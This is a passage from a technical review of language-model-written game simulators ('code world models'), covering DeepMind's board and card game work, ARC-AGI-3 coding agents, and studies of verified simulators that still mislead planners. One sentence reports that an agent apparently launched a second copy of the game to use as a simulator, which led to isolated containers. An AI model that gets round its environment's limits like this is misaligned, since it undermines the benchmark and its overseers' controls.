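The manual corrections matter because most of the rules depend on contact. If the detector draws the skull two pixels too narrow, a correct rule that touching a skull kills the player will predict survival in some fatal collisions, and the mistake won't be visible in the rule's code. The researchers adjusted the outlines until they touched exactly when the objects interacted in the game, so part of the physics in PoE-World's model came from people who already knew how the games work.

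## DeepMind's simulators for board and card games

Board and card games need no object detector, because software can record every position exactly. They are still hard to model because players face opponents, dice and shuffled decks add chance, and many card games hide the most important information. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model write simulators for ten such games. They presented the system at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

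The agent starts with the written rules and recordings of five games between players who move at random. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro uses these to write a simulator in Python. If the game has hidden information, Gemini also writes an inference function, which estimates what the player can't see. The agent then chooses each move by tree search, using 1,000 simulations.

Five of the games have no hidden information: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, backgammon, a larger tic-tac-toe that needs four in a row, and a chess variant on a 5 × 5 board with unfamiliar pieces. The other five do: Leduc poker (played with six cards), gin rummy, a bargaining game, Quadranto, and Hand of War. The researchers made up Quadranto, Hand of War, the larger tic-tac-toe and the chess variant so that Gemini could not have seen their code in training.

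### From recordings to unit tests

The simulator has to follow the format of OpenSpiel, a public library of games. These are its main functions:

- `apply_action` is the transition function.
- `get_legal_actions` lists the moves that the rules allow.
- `get_current_player` reports whose turn it is, or that the game is over.
- `get_observations` returns what each player sees.
- `get_rewards` returns each player's score.

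All of the simulators are deterministic. They treat a shuffle or a roll of the dice as a move by an extra player called "chance", and given that move, only one next state is possible.

Ordinary software turns every recorded move into unit tests. Each test gives the simulator the recorded state and move, then checks whether the resulting state, observations, rewards and legal moves match the recording. Transition accuracy here is the share of tests that pass. The refinement loop uses Thompson sampling, as WorldCoder does, to choose which programs to repair. It ends when every test passes or after 500 queries.

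These tests don't check the probabilities of chance moves. The published function signatures require only a list of possible chance moves, without probabilities. Two dice, for example, have 21 distinguishable rolls. If a planner treats all 21 as equally likely, doubles will come up 29 percent of the time in its simulations instead of 17 percent, and no transition test will fail as a result.

Gemini can also write a value function, which estimates how good an unfinished position is, so that the search doesn't have to play every simulation to the end. The correct value is known only at the end of a game, so Lehrach and colleagues had several value functions compete inside the generated simulator and kept the best. This helped only in the larger tic-tac-toe and in Bargaining.

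### Guessing the hidden cards

Ordinary tree search requires the current state to be known. Information Set Monte Carlo tree search, the variant for hidden information, starts each simulation from a guess at the hidden state and pools the results of all situations that look the same to the player. For example, if the deck is a jack, a queen and a king, and the player holds the king, some simulations give the opponent the queen and others the jack.

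The inference function supplies these guesses, and Lehrach and colleagues tried two kinds. A hidden-history function proposes a complete list of moves since the start of the game, including the deal and everything the opponent did. The simulator replays the list, and a test checks that each replayed observation and each of the player's own moves match the recording. In outline:

```python
state = START
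record = iter(what_i_saw_and_did)
for action in guess_history(what_i_saw_and_did):
    if player_to_move(state) == ME:
        seen, done = next(record)
        assert observation(state, ME) == seen
        assert action == done
    state = apply_action(state, action)
```

A hidden-state function proposes the current state directly, without proposing a history. Its test checks only that the proposed state produces the player's latest observation. Suppose the opponent picked up the seven of hearts two turns ago, and the table no longer shows this. A hidden-state function can propose a state with the seven in the deck and still pass its test, whereas a hidden-history function has to account for the turn on which the card disappeared.

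If a history passes and all its moves are legal in the simulator, it could have happened according to the simulator. In the terms used for POMDP Coder, it lies in the support of the correct belief. This guarantee covers only the recordings tested, and a function may do worse on new games. A hidden-state function lacks even this limited guarantee, because it may propose a state that no sequence of moves can reach.

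On new games of gin rummy, hidden-history functions passed 54 percent of their tests, while hidden-state functions passed 95 percent of theirs, which are weaker. In Quadranto, where two players hunt each other on a 4 × 4 grid and see only which quadrant the other is in, both kinds scored about 99 percent. But when the agent moved second, it beat Gemini 75 to 18 with hidden histories and lost 37 to 54 with hidden states. The difference didn't appear against a stronger opponent, so it may be partly due to how Gemini plays.

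Neither kind of test checks probabilities, and POMDP Coder's coverage doesn't either. In Leduc poker the deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Before any betting, a player with a queen should assign a 40 percent probability to the opponent having a king. An inference function that always gives the opponent a jack when one is left would pass every test on the positions where the player has to move, because the player hasn't seen the opponent's card yet. The planner would then bet as if its queen were winning. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) later built a game in which a wrong inference function passes all 8,156 checks but loses every match.

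Lehrach and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that correct support is already very informative, since so few hidden states fit what a player has seen. That argument is fair for a game such as Quadranto, where the opponent is in one of four squares. It is weaker for poker, where a raise doesn't rule out any card but should change the odds. If opponents raise with 80 percent of their kings, half their queens and 20 percent of their jacks, a raise lifts the probability of a king from 40 to 64 percent. The system assumes that opponents choose among legal moves at random, so even a perfect inference function would leave the probability at 40 percent.

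Some of the generated functions got the odds wrong. In the slides *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making*, co-author Murphy (2026) mentions inference functions that failed because they didn't shuffle the unseen cards. To remove faulty functions, the researchers generate five simulators for each game with hidden information, build an agent on each, and have the agents play one another. They reject any agent that falls too far behind the best. The real game isn't available at this stage, so the matches are played on one of the generated simulators. As a result, a mistake that all five share doesn't put any agent at a disadvantage.

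### Learning without ever seeing the cards

The transition tests need recordings that include the hidden cards, a setting Lehrach and colleagues call "open deck". POMDP Coder also depends on recordings that reveal hidden information. In the "closed deck" setting, the recordings contain only what one player saw and did, and the hidden cards stay hidden even after the game ends.

Without the hidden states, nobody can test whether the simulator moves correctly from one state to the next. The replay test shown above can still be run, and in this setting it also checks the player's final reward. The inference function encodes the observations as a hidden history, the simulator decodes that history back into observations, and the test passes if the two lists of observations match. Another test plays random moves from the simulator's own list of legal moves and checks that the game ends without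 a crash. None of the published closed-deck tests compares that list with the real game's legal moves.

Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026) is the transcript of a talk by Carter Wendelken, another co-author. Wendelken concedes that the remaining check is "not as strong of a test", although it still runs all the generated code.

In theory, a successful replay also gives some information about probabilities. Let *o* be the player's observations, *h* a possible history, and *h̃* the history that the inference function proposed. The simulator *M* then gives the observations a probability of

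$$p_M(o) = \sum_h p_M(o \mid h)\,p_M(h) \;\ge\; p_M(o \mid \tilde h)\,p_M(\tilde h) = p_M(\tilde h)$$

A sum of probabilities is at least as large as any of its terms, and *p<sub>M</sub>*(*o* | *h̃*) is 1 when the replay matches. The published version prints "≤" instead of "≥", which would make the last term an upper bound, but the text correctly calls it a lower bound. With the three-card deck, a player sees a king with probability 1/3. The deal that gives the player the king and the opponent the queen has probability 1/6, so this one history gives a lower bound of 1/6 on the probability of seeing a king.

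The system doesn't use this bound to choose programs. It refines them on the share of tests passed and on whether they crash.

### Programs that agree and are both wrong

In a simple example from Murphy, the real game uses a four-sided die and the generated simulator uses a six-sided one. The inference function returns every recorded roll correctly, the simulator reproduces it, and all tests pass. But the simulator assigns a third of its probability to fives and sixes, which never occur in the real game. Counting matches will never reveal this error, but a score based on probabilities would, as with the two tiger programs.

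Comparing probabilities misses other errors too. Suppose an opponent hides a coin under a cup, and a player wins by correctly guessing which side is up but learns only whether the guess won. In the generated simulator, a wrong guess wins, and the inference function always reports the opposite side of the coin. The two mistakes cancel out. If the coin is fair, the simulator gives every observation the same probability as the real game does, so nobody could tell them apart from recorded games, however many there were. A player can use the simulator without doing any worse, but anyone who uses it to find out which side is up will always get the wrong answer.

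In Bargaining, two players with private values for three kinds of item, X, Y and Z, take turns making offers on how to divide a pool of them. The "rules" that Gemini received, which appear in the published programs, include none of this. They are general advice on haggling, such as opening with an ambitious offer and being ready to walk away. Lehrach and colleagues rely on the rules to keep the hidden part of a closed-deck simulator realistic, and this text could hardly do that.

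In every game, the closed-deck inference function assumes that the opponent values X at 3, Y at 3 and Z at 4. According to a comment in the code, the values are fixed "for reproducibility". The player never sees the opponent's values, so replaying a game cannot show that the assumed values are wrong.

The assumption could easily mislead a planner. In one scenario in the real game, there are three Xs, two Ys and one Z, and one player values only the Z. If that player is the opponent, the program treats an offer of all three Xs as worth 9 points to them, when it is worth nothing.

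The closed-deck Bargaining programs passed all their inference tests on the training recordings and 67 percent on new games. This drop shows overfitting in the parts of the game that the player can see. The invented values don't contribute to it, and a program that passed every test on both the training recordings and new games could still contain them.

Seeing the hidden values during training didn't fully solve the problem. The open-deck Bargaining programs passed every inference test, including those on new games. But the published program draws each of the opponent's values at random between 0 and 10, even though it contains a list of possible starting scenarios in which the whole pool is nearly always worth 10 points to each player. For a pool of one X, two Ys and two Zs, only 21 of the 1,331 combinations that the function can draw make the pool worth 10 points, and the average draw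 makes it worth 25.

Most of these guesses are therefore impossible under the simulator's own rules. They pass because the published replay test doesn't check whether a proposed move is legal. The guarantee about support fails here, and the likelihood bound is uninformative because it only guarantees a probability of at least zero. Adding `assert action in legal_actions(state)` to the loop would catch the error in both Bargaining programs, but it wouldn't help with the coin, the six-sided die or the opponent who always has a jack.

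### Accuracy on new games

Lehrach and colleagues tested the finished programs on 10,000 transitions from 100 new games. Some players in these games moved at random and others used tree search on the real rules, so the test also covers skilled play, unlike the five training games.

For the games without hidden information, the simulators were nearly perfect. Four of the five had a test accuracy of 100 percent, and backgammon had 99.93 percent. Gemini needed between 2 and 17 queries on average. The games with hidden information were harder:

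| Game (open deck) | Transition accuracy, training / test | Inference accuracy, training / test | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 4 |
| Quadranto | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 6 |
| Bargaining | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 23 |
| Hand of War | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.59 / 0.54 | 500 |

Every run on gin rummy used up the whole budget. Transition accuracy for the game is 84 and 79 percent in the paper's text, but 78 and 75 percent in its results table. Lehrach and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the scoring, in which a player "knocks" to end the round, lays down sets of cards one by one, and lets the opponent add to them.

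With a closed deck, inference accuracy on new games was 97 percent for Leduc poker and 95 percent for Quadranto. Hand of War stayed below 95 percent even in training. Accuracy for gin rummy was 6 percent in training and 10 percent on new games. A newer language model would probably do better. Wendelken reports in the Snorkel AI talk that each step up in model size noticeably improved both the simulators and the play.

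### Matches that end with an illegal move

The agent's main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, which read the rules and the five recordings and chose each move directly. The other important opponent used the same tree search as the agent, but on the game's true code. The agent played each opponent 100 times moving first and 100 times moving second. The table combines both sets of matches for the games that end in a win, a draw or a loss.

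| Game | Against Gemini (win–draw–loss) | Wins because Gemini forfeited | Against the true simulator (win–draw–loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5–195–0 | 0 | 0–200–0 |
| Connect Four | 200–0–0 | 3 | 97–0–103 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe | 182–1–17 | 0 | 125–0–75 |
| Backgammon | 200–0–0 | 200 | 15–0–185 |
| Chess variant | 200–0–0 | 189 | 67–73–60 |
| Quadranto | 166–8–26 | 16 | 17–173–10 |
| Hand of War | 68–14–118 | 16 | 51–16–133 |

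A player forfeits by attempting an illegal move or failing to produce a move. Gemini had no list of legal moves and no second try, whereas competitions between language models often allow one or two retries. Gemini forfeited every game of backgammon and nearly every game of the chess variant. These results show that the simulators listed legal moves reliably, but they provide almost no evidence about who plays better.

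A much smaller program can prevent illegal moves. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a function that only checks whether a move is legal. If the function rejects a move, the language model has to choose again. In tests on 145 text games, this stopped every illegal move. With this check, Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games.

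Flash on its own picks a legal chess move 84 percent of the time, according to Murphy's slides. At that rate, it would make 20 legal moves in a row about 3 percent of the time. Lou and colleagues call a full world model "unnecessarily onerous" for complex games where a fairly simple strategy is enough.

Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are better evidence for planning with a simulator. Gemini rarely or never forfeited those games, and 379 of the agent's 382 wins came by ordinary play. The agent also did well at bargaining, where it averaged 8.9 points per game and Gemini averaged 4.0. With the closed deck and an inference function of the kind described above, the averages were closer, at 7.1 for the agent and 6.5 for Gemini. Leduc poker was close to even when the agent moved first, and Lehrach and colleagues note its high variance.

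### Losing to the true simulator

An agent that plans with a correct simulator should do about as well as one that plans with the game's true code. The two did roughly equally well in Connect Four, the chess variant and Quadranto. In backgammon, the agent with the generated simulator lost 185 of 200 matches, although Lehrach and colleagues say that neither side clearly won in any of the games without hidden information.

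Illegal moves can't explain the backgammon result, because the same agent won 98 percent of its matches against a player that picks legal moves at random and never forfeits. The agent must have chosen worse moves, but the paper doesn't explain why. The simulator may have the wrong odds for the dice, though that seems too small a mistake to cause such a lopsided result. Or the 0.07 percent of transitions it gets wrong may affect something important. The problem was not apparent from the simulator's transition accuracy on new games, which was 99.93 percent.

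In Bargaining, the agent using the generated simulator outscored the agent using the true one by 7.8 points to 5.4, even though its guesses about the opponent were mostly impossible. The true simulator therefore isn't quite the upper limit that the researchers take it for. Only the agent with the generated code had a value function, and Bargaining is not a zero-sum game.

Lehrach and colleagues report that their agent lost to Gemini in only one game, Hand of War, a card game in which the higher card wins. The agent also lost to the random player, by 119 matches to 66. It forfeited 50 of the 118 matches it lost to Gemini. The closed-deck agent never forfeited against Gemini and beat it 95 to 67. The researchers suspect that Gemini was freer to invent a simpler representation of the state when it didn't have to match recorded hidden states.

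In gin rummy, the agent beat Gemini by more than 120 points per game, a win that counts towards the claim that the method matches or outperforms Gemini in nine of ten games. But Gemini forfeited 99 percent of the matches when it moved second and all of them when it moved first. Against the true simulator, the agent forfeited 94 percent of its matches and lost by 116 points. Against random play, it lost by 5 points in one turn order and 16 in the other.

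Each of these averages equals 123 points multiplied by the difference between the two players' forfeit rates. For example, the agent's average loss to the true simulator was 115.62 points, which is exactly 0.94 × 123. The same is true of all 18 gin rummy averages for tree search in the paper, so the matches that nobody forfeited apparently contributed nothing, and the results measure which player made an illegal move first.

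The agent's own forfeits probably happen when a game reaches the scoring phase, for which the simulator's rules are wrong. A random player rarely collects a hand good enough to knock, so five random games contain little or nothing of that phase. A skilled opponent reaches it, but Gemini usually forfeited first. That would also explain why the inference functions scored 97 percent in the matches against Gemini and 54 percent on the test games.

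### Verifiable if correct

Lehrach and colleagues list "verifiability" as the first advantage of their method. They argue that the generated program serves as a formal specification of the rules, so a planner can list the valid moves and avoid illegal ones, "contingent on the correctness of the synthesized model". That correctness is most of what a verifier would want to establish. If the program is wrong, the planner avoids only the moves that the program treats as illegal, and in gin rummy it played moves that the game's actual rules forbid.

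The program makes errors easier to find. Anyone can run it on 10,000 new transitions and see which function fails, or read the comment about fixed opponent values and object to it. Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, so a laptop could compare the generated rules with the true ones on all of them. But each of these checks needs information from outside the program, and for these games OpenSpiel already had the true code. There is no such reference for a safety argument about a hospital or a power grid. If the recordings also leave out the hidden state, as in the closed deck, more recordings of the same kind may never be enough to correct the program, and someone would have to look at the hidden state itself, such as the opponent's cards.

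## Coding agents on ARC-AGI-3, with and without an executable model

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of games that come without written rules, whereas DeepMind's simulators began with them. An agent sees a 64 × 64 grid and a list of actions, and has to find out by acting what the actions do, what else changes in the game, and what completes a level. This makes the benchmark a good test of whether an agent that infers rules from experience does better if it writes them down as a program.

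### Scores and memory

About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people can solve all of them. For each level, the score compares the number of actions an agent used with the median for people who completed that level. An agent can test any guess in the game, but every action it uses to do so counts against its score.

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that by December OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent, but only with software that carries the model's reasoning from one move to the next. In the standard test, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, Astra scored 70.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 81.2 percent.

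Memory makes a large difference for other models too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6's improvement to keeping earlier reasoning and compressing long conversations. A fair test of executable models has to give every agent the same memory and tools.

### Four versions of one agent

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, ran such a test in June and July. An earlier agent of Rodionov's had combined all three features in the title, so nobody could tell which of them helped. The new study compares four versions of a simpler agent. Each uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the same files, shell and Python. A small control program sends the prompts and restarts a level after a loss. The versions differ only in their prompts and starting files, and each adds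 something to the one before:

- The text version keeps a written description of the game's rules.
- The executable version also maintains a Python model of the game and code for planning, organised however it likes.
- The simplification version also gets prompts between stretches of play, asking it to replace special cases with shared rules.
- The verification version also has to write its model in a fixed format and reproduce every recorded frame exactly. It starts with templates and checking programs.

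The main checking program replays every attempt since the first level. At each step, it compares the model's predicted frame with the recorded one, cell by cell, and checks whether the model correctly predicts a win or a loss. Another program runs the agent's planner on completed levels and checks that the plan wins inside the model. Codex is prompted to run these checks and to plan with the model, but nothing stops it from acting on a model that fails them. The starting files also include a tool that carries out a plan and stops at the first wrong prediction, but no prompt mentions it.

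Rodionov ran each version with OpenAI's gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.5, each at "high" and "xhigh" reasoning effort. In each of the 16 conditions, the agent played the 25 public games once, with no memory of other games. Each game ran in an isolated container because, in earlier experiments, an agent had apparently started a second copy of the game to use as a simulator.

The table shows average scores out of 100. The numbers in brackets are millions of tokens used, weighted by price so that an output token counts as one and an input token as a sixth or less.

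| Model and effort | Text | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4, high | 34.2 (81) | 33.5 (66) | 30.6 (127) | 39.2 (148) |
| gpt-5.4, xhigh | 40.7 (98) | 44.7 (104) | 53.1 (177) | 53.7 (204) |
| gpt-5.5, high | 58.9 (63) | 51.2 (54) | 58.4 (138) | 65.6 (205) |
| gpt-5.5, xhigh | 72.5 (68) | 69.7 (74) | 73.1 (163) | 74.8 (222) |
| Average | 51.5 (78) | 49.8 (74) | 53.8 (151) | 58.3 (195) |

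Requiring an executable model lowered the score in three of the four settings, by 1.8 points on average across all four. Adding simplification raised the average by 4.0 points, though it lowered the score in the weakest setting. Rodionov suggests that repeated rewriting can damage a model that the agent only partly understands. Adding verification raised the average by another 4.5 points and gave the highest score in all four settings.

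A better language model or more reasoning raised scores more than full verification did. With gpt-5.5 at high effort, switching from text to full verification added 6.8 points and more than tripled the cost. Keeping the text version and raising the effort to xhigh added 13.7 points and used 8 percent more tokens.

With a single run per game, luck can shift an average score by several points. The verification version scored 4.8 on one game with gpt-5.5 at xhigh, although it had scored 100 on the same game with a weaker model. A score of 100 there would have raised its average by 3.8 points, which is more than its lead over the text version in that setting. Its first place in all four settings is more convincing than the size of its lead. If all four versions were equally good, the chance that the same version would come first in every setting would be 1 in 64.

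Rodionov then ran updated text and verification versions with a newer model, gpt-5.6-sol. At the xhigh effort setting, the verification version completed all 183 levels and scored 99.0, while the text version missed five levels and scored 92.3. At the highest effort setting, both completed every level, with scores of 98.8 and 96.0. At that setting, the text version used 10,111 actions, 41 percent fewer than the human total of 17,135, and cost less than a third as much as the verification version.

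Rodionov therefore answers no to the title's question, at least for gpt-5.6-sol at its highest effort on the public games. Verification still helped in every matched comparison, though sometimes only slightly. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, and gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.6-sol came out after the games were public, so their training data may have included material about the games.

### What the text version could still do

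The text version could write any amount of code. It could work out a route with a short script, then find and reuse that script later in the same conversation. The study therefore measures what an agent gains from having to maintain a complete program of the game. Measuring what an agent gains from code in general would require a version without Python, or at least a count of the scripts that the text version wrote.

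It is also hard to tell what caused the gain from verification, because the version with verification added the fixed format, the templates, the checking programs and the demand for exact frames all at once. Rodionov also didn't test verification without simplification. Exact replay might help by drawing the agent's attention to a small visual clue it had overlooked, but a ready-made program structure might help just as much.

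Strong models also write and test world models without being told to. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, which was released before GPT-6.2, played a maze game with guards in a setup where it could run code. Astra wrote separate solvers for the maze, combat and moving patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what it saw. If Rodionov's text version did anything similar, the comparison understates the value of executable models.

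Astra apparently didn't need to run code, though. It scored 99.9 percent on hidden games in a test that preserved its reasoning between moves, and ARC Prize mentions a place to run code only for the separate setup. Under the standard test, where Astra had only its notes from earlier moves, it scored 62.7 percent. It wrote those notes in its own shorthand, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position, load and direction.

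The preserved reasoning is hidden even from ARC Prize, so an agent can play nearly perfectly while nobody outside the developer can read what it knows about the rules. A safety argument requires a world model that people can inspect. The agent may therefore have to write a program even if the program adds nothing to the score.

Comparing other agents doesn't settle whether an executable model helps, because they differ in far more than how they represent the rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores on the public games, including 100 percent for Tycho, 78.4 percent for OPINE-World and 38.1 percent for DreamTeam. All three agents build executable world models and were submitted between May and July.

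### Learning from other agents' logs

*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) learns from recordings of an agent in seven text environments, including a simulated household, an online shop and the word game Wordle. It can't run experiments of its own. From each environment's logs and a short description, a language model writes a Python program that keeps a belief about the hidden state. The program predicts the next text, then uses the actual text to correct its belief. A refinement loop repairs the program, accepting a repair only if it reduces errors on logs that the language model didn't use to write the program.

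To test the programs, Bai and colleagues had an agent consider up to eight actions at each step. The program predicted the result of each action, and a language model chose which one to take. The agent succeeded in 76.4 percent of tasks, averaged over the seven environments. When a language model made the predictions instead, the agent succeeded in 75.7 percent and used about 64,000 more tokens per task.

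An agent with no world model succeeded in 74.4 percent, two percentage points less than with the program. That difference comes entirely from the Maze environment, where the program raised success from 83.3 to 100 percent. Every method's Maze score is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that the test had very few mazes. On the other six environments, the agent without a world model did slightly better, with 72.9 percent compared with 72.4 percent. In the simulated household, looking ahead with the program cut success from 17.5 to 6 percent.

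Better predictions didn't produce better decisions either. A second version of PatchWorld also looks up texts that it has seen before. The lookup raised the word overlap between its predictions and the real observations from 0.57 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, but success fell to 72.9 percent. Bai and colleagues explain that a prediction can get the wording right without showing which action is better. This is plausible, but about two thirds of the drop again comes from Maze.

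The choice of examples had a larger effect. PatchWorld's prompt shows the language model both successes and failures for each type of action. Success fell by 12.9 points without this selection. Logs from a competent agent contain mostly successes, a problem that POMDP Coder's lava demonstrations also had.

### Half a model of Montezuma's Revenge

Mind-Studio, Dong and colleagues' system for writing Atari simulators, also learns from recordings. Its program for Montezuma's Revenge was 48.7 percent accurate on the moves an agent chose. The game is mostly climbing and jumping, but when Dong and colleagues checked every available move, the program was correct at most 1 percent of the time for up, down and the jump button, compared with about half the time for left and right.

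The program is also deterministic, so it can't represent enemies that reappear at random. A move that looks safe in the simulation may be fatal in the game. A one-pixel error in one frame also grows over the eight frames of each prediction.

Dong and colleagues compared pairs of world models 56 times. The more accurate model did better in 16 comparisons, worse in 12 and equally well in 28. The split between 16 and 12 is close to what chance would give, but they call accuracy a useful guide to success because they count the ties, so that the more accurate model did at least as well in 44 comparisons. They also tried returning the program's failures to the language model for repair, but left that step out because the gains were inconsistent.

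### Inferring rules and translating them

Language models can now infer the rules of unfamiliar games from play, which they often couldn't do as recently as May. Rodionov summarises ARC Prize's review of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In some attempts, the model identified what an action did but didn't fit it into a correct general rule. In others, it assumed the rules of a familiar game, or completed a level without learning anything that worked on the next. By September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels.

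In an experiment described in the next section, language models translated written rules but did not infer an omitted one. Agents probably do better on ARC-AGI-3 because they can act, and its designers made sure that the rules can be found that way. An agent that misses an essential rule gets stuck, so it can tell that something is wrong. The games are also deterministic, with fixed mechanics and goals, and ARC Prize cautions that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. PatchWorld and Mind-Studio learned only from recordings, and their programs were much less reliable.

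The two tasks also differ in how the resulting programs can be checked. If a language model translates a rulebook, a reviewer can compare the program with the rulebook line by line, including rules that never came up in play, but there is no such reference for an inferred program. Rodionov's exact replay is a stricter acceptance test than most, since one wrong cell among 4,096 counts as a failure, but it only covers what the agent did. In the small grid with the locked door, a program could reproduce the seven-action solution exactly and still be wrong about any of the other 253 state-action pairs.

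The benchmark's scoring makes this worse, because it rewards agents for taking as few actions as possible. With gpt-5.6-sol at the highest effort, the verification version needed about 42 actions per level, compared with about 94 for people. Those 42 actions are also nearly all the data that a level provides for checking the agent's program. An agent that had to produce a trustworthy model would need to keep experimenting after it knew how to win, especially in situations where several programs fit the recordings but predict different results.

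## Simulators that pass their tests and still mislead the planner

An acceptance test checks a program on a sample of situations, but a planner uses the program in situations that its search selects. If those situations differ enough from the sample, the program can pass the test perfectly and still be wrong where the planner relies on it. Aguilar Martín, who built the game with the wrong inference function mentioned earlier, measured how often this happens and how much it worsens the planner's results.

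The setup follows DeepMind's method for board games. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family write the programs, usually with 40 recorded games of random play as data. A tree search that plans with the finished program then plays against the same search using the true rules. The whole study cost about $2 in API fees, so other researchers can easily afford to repeat it, which is important because it is the work of a single author.

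### Small games where passing was enough

The first experiments did not show this problem. Two smaller GPT-5.4 models each wrote five programs per game for three games: a 6 × 6 tic-tac-toe that needs four in a row, the chess variant from DeepMind's study, and Trike, in which both players move the same pawn. The prompt contained the complete rules. The 23 programs that passed the acceptance test were at most 0.8 percentage points less accurate in the positions the planner searched than in the random games. The other seven failed, including all five that the smallest model wrote for the chess variant. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, an exhaustive comparison found no error that could affect a planner.

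A program that is right everywhere the planner looks is as good as the real environment. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner scored 7.5 with both a generated program and the true environment, while random actions scored 3.8. When a language model predicted the next states instead, the planner scored 0.0. This result is hard to interpret because the search looked two steps ahead instead of three, and the software treated every unreadable reply as a prediction that nothing would change.

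### A tiebreak that random players rarely reach

A wrong program can pass its tests and still mislead the planner only if random players hardly ever trigger the rule it gets wrong but skilled players trigger it often. Aguilar Martín tried six extra rules in Connect Four and the chess variant and found none that met both conditions. In Connect Four, anything a planner could force also happened regularly in random games. For example, a rule that a player wins by filling the top of the centre column decided 12 percent of them.

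The chess variant was more promising because skilled players survive longer. In games between planners, 43 percent reached the 100-move limit, compared with 3 percent of random games. Aguilar Martín therefore added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces at the limit, where the original rules declare a draw. The tiebreak decided 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5 percent) and, according to the paper, about half of skilled games. The second figure looks too high, because in another of the paper's measurements only 27.5 percent of skilled games reached the limit. Skilled play still triggers the rule far more often than random play.

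To isolate the effect of the tiebreak, Aguilar Martín wrote a program by hand that was correct except for omitting that rule. It agreed with the true rules on more than 98 percent of the positions its planner visited. Over 2,400 games against a planner with the true rules, the planner using this program scored 40.4 percent, counting a draw as half a win. In a control match where both sides used the true rules, the score was 49.5 percent. Omitting the tiebreak therefore lowered the score by 9.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 6.5 to 11.7. Agreement stayed high because positions at the limit with unequal material made up less than 1 percent of those visited.

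GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from rules that omitted the tiebreak. In ten of the 20 runs, the tiebreak had decided at least one of the recorded games, and none of those programs passed the test. In the other ten runs, nine programs passed. All nine did worse than the control, with an average play cost of 0.154. They probably contained small errors besides the missing tiebreak. When the prompt included the tiebreak, all 20 programs passed and the play cost fell to 0.024.

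### The expected harm from a missed rule

The rarity *r* of a rule is the probability that one random play-through triggers it. A single test game misses the rule with probability 1 − *r*, so *N* independent games all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If they do, a program without the rule passes, and its planner loses the play cost. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm from leaving out the rule:

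$$\text{expected harm} = \text{play cost} \times (1-r)^N$$

For the tiebreak, *r* is 0.0253. The chance that all forty games miss it is 0.9747<sup>40</sup>, or about 36 percent. The expected harm is therefore 0.091 × 0.36, or about 0.03 of a win per game. Getting the chance of a miss below 1 percent takes about 180 games.

Aguilar Martín made the tiebreak more or less rare by changing the move limit. The last column follows from the formula.

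| Move limit | Random games decided by the tiebreak | Chance that 40 games miss it | Games needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.7% | 1% | 41 |
| 80 | 5.6% | 10% | 80 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 36% | 180 |
| 120 | 1.1% | 63% | 405 |
| 140 | 0.7% | 77% | 685 |

An error in a rarely triggered rule is harder to detect but not necessarily less harmful. When the move limit rose from 30 to 100, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44 to 7 percent. The share of skilled games that reached it stayed between 18 and 28 percent, and the differences could be chance. The harm to play therefore stays roughly constant while the test gets weaker. These figures come from one game, whereas the factor (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup> is exact.

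*N* counts only fresh games, so rechecking the same 40 recordings after every repair doesn't increase it. The formula also assumes that the language model includes every rule that the recordings reveal. If it doesn't, the real harm can be larger than the formula gives.

The formula is hard to use directly because nobody knows the rarity of a rule they haven't thought of. But it also works in reverse. Suppose someone fixes a program and then tests it on *N* fresh random games without finding an error. With confidence 1 − δ, the share of random games that would reveal an error is then at most

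$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

After *N* random games without an error, the upper bound on the error rate at 95 percent confidence is about 3/*N*. After forty clean games, errors could still occur in up to 7.5 percent of random games, and showing that they occur in fewer than one in a million would take three million clean games. Aguilar Martín states the theorem for inference functions, but the same argument applies to any error that a test game would expose.

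This guarantee applies to random play and is much weaker for skilled play, because a skilled player may always choose moves that a random player chooses only occasionally. With *b* options per turn and *d* turns, the bound can grow by a factor of *b<sup>d</sup>*. For Leduc poker the factor is 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561. Even after 8,000 random games without an error, the bound for skilled play is above 100 percent, so it doesn't limit how often a skilled player will meet an error.

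### Why recordings can't supply a rule they never show

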